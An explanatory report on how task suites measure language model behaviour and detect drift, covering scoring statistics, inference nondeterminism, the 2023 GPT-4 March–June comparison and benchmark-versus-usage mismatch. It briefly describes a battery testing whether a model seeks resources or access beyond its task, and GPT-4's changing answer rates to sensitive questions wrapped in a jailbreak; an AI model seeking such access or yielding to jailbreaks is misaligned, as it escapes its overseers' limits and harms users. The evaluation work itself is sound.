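# Task suites for evaluating language model behaviour and detecting drift: how they are built and what they can show

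## Task suites, behaviour and drift: the basic terms

A task suite, or battery, is a fixed set of prompts for a language model together with a rule for scoring the replies. Developers, auditors and researchers run suites to describe how a model behaves, such as how often it gets algebra right or refuses a dangerous request. They also run the same suite again weeks or months later to find out whether the model has changed. Many users reach a model through a company that runs it on its own machines, and that company can change the model while keeping the same name.

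### From a prompt to a score

An item is a prompt together with the rule for scoring its reply. Some items are very easy to score. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU, a well-known test of knowledge. They had each model produce only five tokens (words or pieces of words) in reply, so scoring meant checking a letter.

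Behaviour is harder to score when there is no answer key. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access beyond what its task needs. The battery for this has 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six paraphrases each. A model judge (a second language model that scores the first one's replies) labels each reply as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. Only declining counts as aligned. Another author might have counted hedging as aligned too, which would give a higher percentage for the same replies.

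The tester also has to fix the settings: the instructions that precede the prompt, how randomly the model chooses words, whether it may reason before it answers, and how many times to send each prompt. The aggregate score is usually an average over items.

That average estimates something, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, spell out what. Let X be a request from some population of requests P, let M(X) be the model's reply, and let the scoring rule L give 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy is the expected score over the population:

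$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\,[L(M(X))]$$

The tester cannot run the whole population, so they run N items and measure the share that the model gets right. If the items are independent random draws from P, that share has a standard error of √(γ(1−γ)/N). For a model with a true accuracy γ of 80%, the standard error with 180 independent items is about 3 percentage points. Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, though. If the model always got all six versions of a question right or all six wrong, 180 prompts would provide no more information than 30, and the standard error would be about 7 points. Kaplan treats the question as the statistical unit for this reason.

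Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that real items are "potentially hand curated" but model them as random draws anyway. This assumption is convenient but false for most suites, because someone picked the items for being clear, hard, easy to score or already in an older test. The formula then gives the error from sampling more questions of the kind that person picks, but leaves out how those questions differ from what users send. Suppose a model gets 90% of coding requests right and 60% of everything else. It scores 75% on a suite that is half coding, but if only a tenth of real requests concern code, its accuracy on them is 63%. Adding items in the same proportions will not close that gap.

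In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the suite, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions is partly luck. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the suite, which may still be quite different from what people ask.

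### What sits behind a model's name

A tester sends prompts to an endpoint, a named address where a provider makes a model available to programs. The replies come from the served model, which combines the weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or developer puts before the user's), the sampling settings, and the serving software and hardware. Every score measures the combined effect of these parts.

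Providers offer stable versions of their models called snapshots, which are dated and which they promise not to change. Model names can be misleading, however. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, so the weights behind it can change, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic warns that even a fixed snapshot can show occasional "minor differences in observable behavior", because the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay the same.

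Quite a lot can move, then, while a name stands still:

- **Weights.** Behind an alias, or a name that carries no promise, a provider can train the model further. It can also quantize it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save money.
- **System prompt.** Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. Accounts of the incidents blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
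- **Reasoning setting.** Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers barely shifted while it reasoned first, but shifted clearly with reasoning off. The weights were identical.
- **Numerical precision, serving software and chips.** Changes here alter the arithmetic slightly, with effects that come up below.
- **The product around the model.** Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what Anthropic's command-line program sends along with a user's question by default: a software-engineering system prompt of 17,766 characters and declarations of 30 tools.

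In June and again in August 2026, Huang put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6, under its fixed identifier. With reasoning off, a bias tied to the order of the answer options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. A second bias, tied to whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", stayed at −0.273. Two dilemmas about animals began to draw refusals. Huang concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". This seems right, though the halving rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts and Huang could not tell which part of the serving system had changed.

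### Drift, and what can pass for it

Drift is a systematic change over time in how a served model responds to the same requests. The definition requires a systematic change because replies vary from run to run anyway. For each prompt, a served model has a probability distribution over possible replies, and drift means that this distribution has changed for at least some prompts. Chauvin and colleagues take the strict view that two endpoints are equivalent only if their distributions agree on every prompt.

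*RADE* (2026) is a framework for systems that may answer a request, abstain or escalate it. It uses a coarser measure, the probability that two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request.

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x. D can be above zero because an update improved the model's behaviour. It can also be above zero without any drift, because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes produce different outcomes for the same request. D does not detect a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, since both count as "answer".

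Drift can also be classified by what happens to the model behind a name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) uses "version drift" for cases where the model behind an identifier stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, and "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model. Facchini had audited four models for bias in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired, a third was no longer available through the route the audit had used, and the fourth, still under its old name, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. In practice, a user cannot tell from a reply which kind of drift has occurred, or whether any has.

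Several other things can change a model's score or reputation while the served model stays the same. One is a change in the questions. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords test problems and counts how often a model's answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It calls these flips "positive drift" and "negative drift", but they measure sensitivity to phrasing rather than change over time.

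The scorer can also change, especially when it is a served model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an evaluator, under a dated snapshot name. In May 2026, a measure of coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, but that is too strong, because a fault in the test software could also produce eight zeros. With either explanation, it would be wrong to read the June figures as a change in the system under test.

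Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if the biases stay constant and the judge can detect at least part of the change. A tester can help meet the first condition by keeping the old replies and having the current judge score them again alongside the new ones.

In 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay from that year, reports that sceptics' preferred explanation was that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. Stored replies to fixed prompts are much better evidence of whether a model has got worse than users' memories are.

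### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and it then usually draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate how temperature (T) changes the probabilities of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.637. This rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the reply.

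At temperature zero the software normally picks the token with the highest score, but hosted models often still give different replies to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, servers process many people's requests together in a batch. The graphics chips arrange their additions according to the size of the input, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, so the same request can get slightly different scores depending on what else is in the batch. This usually doesn't change the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this is why the same prompt can produce different text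 alone and in a batch.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by engineers at the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, attributes this to the fact that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The engineers found that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, is mostly not the cause. According to a forum summary of the post, they ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, but all 1,000 runs agreed after they made the arithmetic independent of the batch.

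Number format also affects how much results vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on mathematics and coding problems. Its instability figures are roughly four to eleven times as large for BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits. Kübler and colleagues cite that work for deviations of up to 9% in the accuracy of reasoning models with no real change to the model. Fixing the random seed removes variation from sampling but not from batching, which an outside tester cannot control. The tester can, however, run a null test, which compares the model with itself, to see how much the score moves when the model has not changed.

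### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a model can do under suitable prompting, while behaviour is what it does in response to a given prompt. If a model that used to return bare code now adds a friendly explanation around it, a scoring rule that runs the whole reply as a program will record a failure, even if the code is as good as before. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes this point about the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It also suggests that behaviour will change more than capabilities, because capabilities come from a long and expensive first stage of training, while the fine-tuning that shapes behaviour is cheap and providers repeat it regularly.

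A lower score is evidence that a model's behaviour has changed. It takes a further test, with other prompts or more lenient scoring, to show whether the model has lost a capability. The distinction matters when deciding what to do next, because a new prompt can often restore a behaviour but can't restore a lost capability.

### Describing behaviour and detecting change

The same suite can in principle be used both to describe a model's behaviour and to detect drift, but the two purposes call for different items. Items for describing behaviour should resemble the requests of interest in kind and proportion, including the easy ones. If a model handles nine requests in ten without trouble, a suite that leaves those requests out will understate how often the model succeeds.

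An item helps detect a change only if its score might move. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, meaning to be right in one run and wrong in the other, but they grant that those items matter for interpreting the accuracy figure itself. Suppose an update breaks 60 items out of 1,000, repairs 40 and leaves the rest unchanged. Only the 100 items that flipped provide evidence of a decline, so a tester who could have predicted which ones would flip would have needed just a tenth of the suite. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on those 100 items and by 2 points on the full suite, but only the full-suite figure could be used to judge the model's general performance.

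Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the probabilities it reports for the most likely tokens over time. This test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show what the change did.

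## The 2023 ChatGPT comparison and the dispute over it

In July 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley released a paper that seemed to confirm the complaints of GPT-4 users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers that the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave to the same questions. The most widely reported result was that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*), and headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. By the start of August, two critics had shown that the prime test couldn't support that conclusion, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou had replaced the test.

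Both versions were dated snapshots. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the June models on 13 June and gave two weeks' notice that the plain name "gpt-4" would switch to the June version. Anyone who asked for gpt-4-0314 by name kept the March model. The study therefore compares a model with its announced replacement. On 27 June, drift did affect programs that called plain "gpt-4". But the study offers no evidence for the rumour, popular at the time, that OpenAI was deliberately degrading GPT-4 to save money. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Zaharia confirmed that the authors weren't suggesting this.

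### Eight tasks, chosen for two reasons

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for their choice of tasks: researchers often use them to evaluate language models, and they are "relatively objective and thus easy-to-evaluate". Tasks that are common in research, such as checking whether 17,077 is prime, aren't necessarily common in ordinary chatbot use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets don't cover ChatGPT's behaviour comprehensively, and say they wanted to demonstrate substantial drift on simple tasks, "not to provide a holistic assessment". Convenient tasks can do that, because a large change on a single task is enough to show that something changed.

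They sent each question as a user prompt, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. They gave each task one main score. For every task, they also measured the length of the reply in characters and the "mismatch", the share of prompts on which the two versions gave different final answers.

The first release had four tasks, and the August revision added four more, according to the changelog of the authors' data repository, *LLM Drifts*. These are the main scores from the final version:

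| Task | Items | What the score counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 1,000 | Correct answers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 500 | Correct answers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Questions answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
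| Multi-step factual questions | 7,405 | Exact matches | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| Code | 50 | Programs accepted as sent | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct answers | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact matches | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

The two models often moved in opposite directions, and GPT-4 improved on some tasks. Its biggest gain was on the multi-step factual questions, which it answered as an agent inside LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It scored only 1.2% on these questions in March. Since it got 86.6% on medical exam questions, the low score seems to reflect trouble with the required format more than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. When the sensitive questions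 were wrapped in this prompt, GPT-4 gave direct answers to 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

Some of the changes are small enough that sampling error could explain them. If the March and June scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 2.9 points for GPT-4's 2.6-point gain on visual puzzles and about 2.8 points for its 4.5-point loss on the medical exam. Comparing the versions item by item might make these estimates more precise. The changes on the two mathematical tasks are far too large for sampling error to explain.

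The opinion survey also included a null test, one of the paper's strengths, in which each version was run twice and compared with itself. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of the questions, while the two March runs disagreed on 2.8% and the two June runs on 7.0%. Most of the 27% therefore reflects a real difference between the versions, even though GPT-3.5's overall response rate hardly changed.

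### A test on which the answer was always yes

All 500 numbers in the original prime test were prime. They came from a dataset in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which studied how models justify wrong answers. When GPT-4 wrongly answers that 9,677 is not prime, it then offers a false factorisation, such as 13 × 745, and the researchers can ask in a fresh conversation whether 13 is a factor. They used only primes so that every wrong answer would come with a specific false claim to check.

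The same set is a poor measure of accuracy, because it can't distinguish a model that tests numbers from one that answers "prime" to everything. Let a_p be the share of primes that a model gets right and a_c the share of composites (whole numbers that have a divisor besides 1 and themselves). On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}a_p + \tfrac{1}{2}a_c$$

A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on an all-prime test, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. Both score 50% on the balanced test. If an update switches a model from the first answer to the second, its score on the all-prime test falls from 100% to 0%, even though it could never tell primes from composites.

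In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that roughly this had happened. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task.

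Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a large drop, though much smaller than the earlier one from 97.6% to 2.4%. If the March model had answered "prime" to almost everything, it should have scored about 50% on this balanced test rather than 84.0%.

### Two kinds of composite number

The paper's confusion matrices cross-tabulate the right answers with the model's answers, so accuracy can be calculated separately for primes and composites. In March, GPT-4's correct answers on composites made up 35.2% of all 1,000 items. Half the items were composites, so it got 70.4% of the composites right. The other figures for the models are calculated the same way, and the last two rows show simple rules for comparison.

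| | Primes right | Composites right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% |

Both sides describe the June version of GPT-4 in the same way. It answered "composite" 98.7% of the time (the paper's text gives 99.7% because of an addition error). It also did better than the March version on composite numbers, which a test containing only primes could not have shown.

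The two sides disagree about the March version because they tested it on different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled uniformly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Of these 16,907 numbers, 11,401 (67.4%) are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes in the same range and excluded any with a prime factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take a shortcut such as checking the last digit. Only 906 composites in the range, about one in nineteen, meet that condition.

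A rule that looks only at the last digit would score 83.7% on the authors' balanced test, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March, but would get every one of the critics' composites wrong. The authors report that the March model correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5. If it did so every time, those numbers account for about 337 of the 352 composites it got right, leaving only about 15 correct answers among the remaining 163. The exact split depends on which numbers the authors drew, but the share of the remaining composites it got right could hardly be above a fifth. A model that also caught every multiple of 3 would have got about 82% of all the composites right, well above GPT-4's 70.4%.

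The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The March model could spot an obvious composite and called nearly every other number prime, which looks like always guessing "prime" on the numbers the critics tested and like decent accuracy on the numbers the authors tested. The authors have released every reply, so anyone can check this explanation number by number.

Both choices of composites are reasonable, but they measure different things. The uniform sample estimates accuracy on a composite picked at random, and most of those are easy. The critics' sample is better for finding out whether a model tests for divisors, but it is a severe test. A model that correctly tried every prime up to 29 and then stopped would score zero on it, despite catching about 95% of all composites in the range. The March model scored 70.4% on the uniform sample, so it wasn't doing even this partial check.

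The replies are also consistent with this explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an answer about 19,997 that lists all the primes the model needs to try and states that none divides the number, without doing any division. They believe the models mostly imitated the procedure without carrying it out. Chen and colleagues looked at eight randomly chosen replies from the March model and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. But the last-digit rule would, on average, also get about seven out of eight right.

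The critics' description does not fit every reply, since some include actual quotients. In one about 4,323, the model correctly wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441, but added "with a remainder" when there is none. It made the same mistake with 11, which goes into 4,323 exactly 393 times, and concluded that the number was prime. The model was doing some arithmetic but gave its usual answer regardless of the result.

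### Why the default answer changed

Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have changed GPT-4's default answer by fine-tuning it on fewer primes and more composites after March. A simpler explanation is that the June model stopped writing out its reasoning steps.

The prompts told the models to "think step by step" before answering. This technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, usually helps because the model can use the intermediate results it has already written. GPT-4's average reply in the prime test shrank from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the step-by-step instruction, and GPT-4's scores were much closer together:

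| GPT-4 | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 points |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 points |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | +56.6 points |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 points |

Without the instruction, the fall on the prime test is less than 9 points, compared with 33 points with it.

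Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why the June model defaulted to "composite". They tested GPT-4 by May 2023, before the June version came out. When they asked it directly whether a number was prime, GPT-4 nearly always began with a yes or a no, and it got fewer than half of the 500 primes right. When they added "Let's think step by step", the error rate fell to 10% or less. So the older GPT-4 already tended to answer "no" when it answered at once, and "yes" when it first wrote out a list of possible divisors and found none. An update that made the model skip the list would change most of its answers from "prime" to "composite", even if the number of primes in its fine-tuning data stayed the same. Kapoor's suggestion could still be right, but it isn't needed to explain the change.

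GPT-3.5's results show how much the order of a reply can affect its score. In March, the model tended to write "[No]" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime. The scoring rule took the first answer, so it marked these replies wrong. In June, the model's score rose partly because it gave its answer after its reasoning.

The happy-number task, added in August, is a better test of whether the model really did the working. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. For each question, the model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, and the right answers ranged from 0 to 4.

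Counting the happy numbers in an interval can't be done with a last-digit trick. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "1" would score about 33%. The June version of GPT-4 gave that answer about three-quarters of the time and scored 35.2%. The March version scored 83.6%, and most of its failures were replies with no usable answer. Its correct answers were spread across all the possible counts, which is hard to explain unless it carried out most of the calculation. The critics' claim that the models only appeared to reason may be largely right for primes, but it doesn't extend to this task, which the critics hadn't seen when they wrote.

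### Code that was correct but wouldn't run

The coding task had a similar problem with what its score measured. The authors used the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, so that the models were unlikely to have seen solutions in training. Each prompt ended by asking for only the code. They submitted each reply, unedited, to LeetCode's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10%.

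The June programs failed mainly because the model put a line of three backquotes before and after its code, which makes a chat window display the text as a program. Python can't run those lines. Someone who reanalysed the data removed the extra text and resubmitted the June programs. According to counts a user quoted in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, 26 of 50 programs were accepted in March, 5 in June as sent, and 35 in June after the clean-up. The later version of Chen and colleagues' paper reports the same rise, from 52% in March to 70% in June.

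At least 30 of the June model's failures were therefore correct programs that failed only because of the formatting around the code. The improvement of nine problems is less certain than it looks, because with 50 problems the 18-point gap has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The data provide some evidence that coding ability improved and none that it declined.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objects that the comparison counted a helpful addition against the newer model and never checked whether the code was correct. The second objection isn't quite right, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests. The first has a fair answer, since the prompt asked for code and nothing else, and the March model had usually complied. If a company fed replies straight into other software, its success rate would have fallen from about half to a tenth. The strict score is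 the right one for that company, but the lenient score is right for someone who copies code out of a chat window.

### Which claims survive

The claim that GPT-4's behaviour changed substantially between March and June is well supported, and the critics agree with it. In a talk that October, after the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still found "no evidence of capability degradation" but accepted that the model responded differently to certain prompts.

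Their verdict on capability is convincing for code and for primes, where the March model had shown so little ability to tell hard composites from primes that it had little to lose. It is weaker for happy numbers, where the March model clearly could do the task and the June model didn't. The two models scored nearly the same without the step-by-step instruction, so a plausible guess is that the June model had stopped using a method and might have done as well as before if a different prompt had got it to write out the steps.

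Chen and colleagues propose that many of the changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. This fits its failure to follow requests to think step by step and to return only code. They also tested a separate set of simple instructions, such as to stop apologising or to format text in a certain way, and the June model failed to follow most of them. These results are good evidence that the model followed these instructions less often, but they can't establish the paper's stronger claim that it had become less able to follow them.

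The suite could not establish that GPT-4 had got worse overall, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Two days after the paper's release, OpenAI wrote that most of its own metrics had improved but that performance might have fallen on some tasks.

Some independent evidence favours the March version of GPT-4. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) ranks models by having people put their own prompts to two of them and vote for the better reply. It rated the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which implies that the older model would win about 57% of direct comparisons. LMSYS warned that its users might have changed over the summer, and that the March version had never been compared with the newer competing models. It then added the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes the model was still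 performing strongly. The users who complained may have been right, though the difference was much smaller than the prime test results suggested. The two versions of GPT-3.5 were almost level, at 1106 for March and 1112 for June, even though the newer one had gained 27 points on the prime test and lost 20 on code.

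## Choosing tasks by frequency of use

When testers choose "frequently used" tasks, they may mean tasks that are common in published evaluations, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023, or tasks that are common among the requests people send to models. Multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra, for example, are routine in research but presumably rare in everyday chat.

### Tasks that are common in research

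A tester who uses a well-known benchmark gets a settled scoring rule and can compare the result with published figures for many other models. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, took this to its limit. Working at an Australian bank, Hudson compared 288 models for banking work without running a single new test, using published scores on 452 benchmarks. Each benchmark b gets a weight:

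$$w_b = \text{discrimination}_b \times \text{coverage}_b \times \text{recency}_b$$

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency depends on how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. Coverage measures a benchmark's popularity among evaluators, and Hudson calls it "a confidence weight rather than a validity weight". Wide reporting gives more evidence about how models rank on a benchmark, but doesn't make its questions more relevant to a bank. A test with a discrimination of 0.9, coverage of 0.2 and recency of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, the product of the three. Hudson concedes that a specialist compliance test could get a low weight in this way.

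The discrimination term is needed because popular tests become less useful over time. Once the best models all score above 90%, the test can hardly rank them. Popular questions and their answers also leak into training data. Leaks make models look more capable than they are, and can also look like drift. If an updated model was trained on the answers and the old one wasn't, the score rises even though the new model would do no better on fresh questions.

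Private questions avoid most of this, but Hudson says they require a bank's staff to vet each supplier's security before testing its model, write questions that distinguish between the leading models, and revise those questions as products and regulations change.

### What people ask for

The argument for choosing tasks that people often give to models is that these tasks are relevant. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) builds its daily test from everyday tasks for this reason. Finding out which tasks are common requires usage records, most of which belong to the companies that run the models.

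OpenAI's study of its own records, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. One language model removed personal details, and another sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. To check the sorting, the team compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The sample covers only consumer accounts and excludes users who had opted out of sharing data for training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users and deleted conversations.

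| Topic | Share of messages, mid-2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

Over the whole period, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, programming 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied.

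Coding appears to be more common among Claude's users. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related conversations concerned coding. Part of the gap arises because most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work, but even among ChatGPT's work-related messages, technical help of every kind made up just over 10%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers have moved to tools outside the ChatGPT app, which their sample would miss.

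In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In its chat and Cowork products, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were counted separately.

What people ask for also changes quickly. Earlier editions used week-long samples, such as Anthropic's from 5 to 12 February 2026, but the June edition samples continuously. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The Decoder reported a slower change, with the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai falling from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. A suite drawn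 from a single week of logs may therefore poorly represent the next season's requests.

### How far benchmarks are from use

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from data that matched more than four million Claude prompts to job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts and the top 500 for just under 80%, with some 34,500 others making up the rest. Miller and Tang assigned the top 100 by hand to six broad capabilities and looked for benchmarks that tested each. They found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, which by their weighting was relevant to 58.9% of that use, or for data structuring, which was relevant to only 4%.

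*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 6,070 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with 3,083 items from ClimaQA, a climate benchmark. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users. About 60% of the benchmark's items were requests for facts, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. These differences in question type remained when only atmospheric science questions were compared. However, the comparison covers only one benchmark, and both of its parts were made from graduate-level textbooks, so a mismatch with the public's questions is unsurprising.

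In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) with the US labour market. Programming dominated the benchmarks. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of management work is digital, and legal work made up 0.3%, although 70% of it is digital. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

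A suite full of programming tasks is badly out of line with the US labour market, but much less so with what Claude's users ask for. Computing and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' figures and 4% by Anthropic's, but roughly 30% of Claude use. Management, which accounts for about 4% of Claude sessions and 7% of US jobs, is underrepresented in suites by either measure.

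### Building a suite from real requests

Logs are messy, and turning them into items takes a lot of discarding. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, built a suite from the records of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for developers. They went through five stages:

1. They grouped 450,766 calls to the model into 110,170 sessions and kept the 76,155 in which the agent had tools to use. These sessions defined the population the suite should represent.
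2. They removed noise and repeated attempts, which left 40,713 sessions. From these they sampled common categories in proportion to their share and gave rare categories a guaranteed minimum.
3. For each sampled session, they rebuilt the files and software the agent would need, and rewrote the user's message so that it made sense alone and revealed nothing private.
4. They wrote a program to check each result, for example by looking for a file with the right contents. Tasks that called for taste had to go.
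5. They ran trial attempts to find broken tasks, and a final review cut 414 candidates to 281.

About one session in 270 became an item. To check whether the filtering had distorted the mix, Lv and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the suite and the original sessions. This measure is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. It was at most 0.0448 bits for task type, number of user messages, available tools and number of tool calls.

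That is good evidence that the categories kept their proportions, but it shows little about difficulty. Within a category, the tasks a program can check may be easier or harder than the ones it can't, and reweighting the categories won't correct for that.

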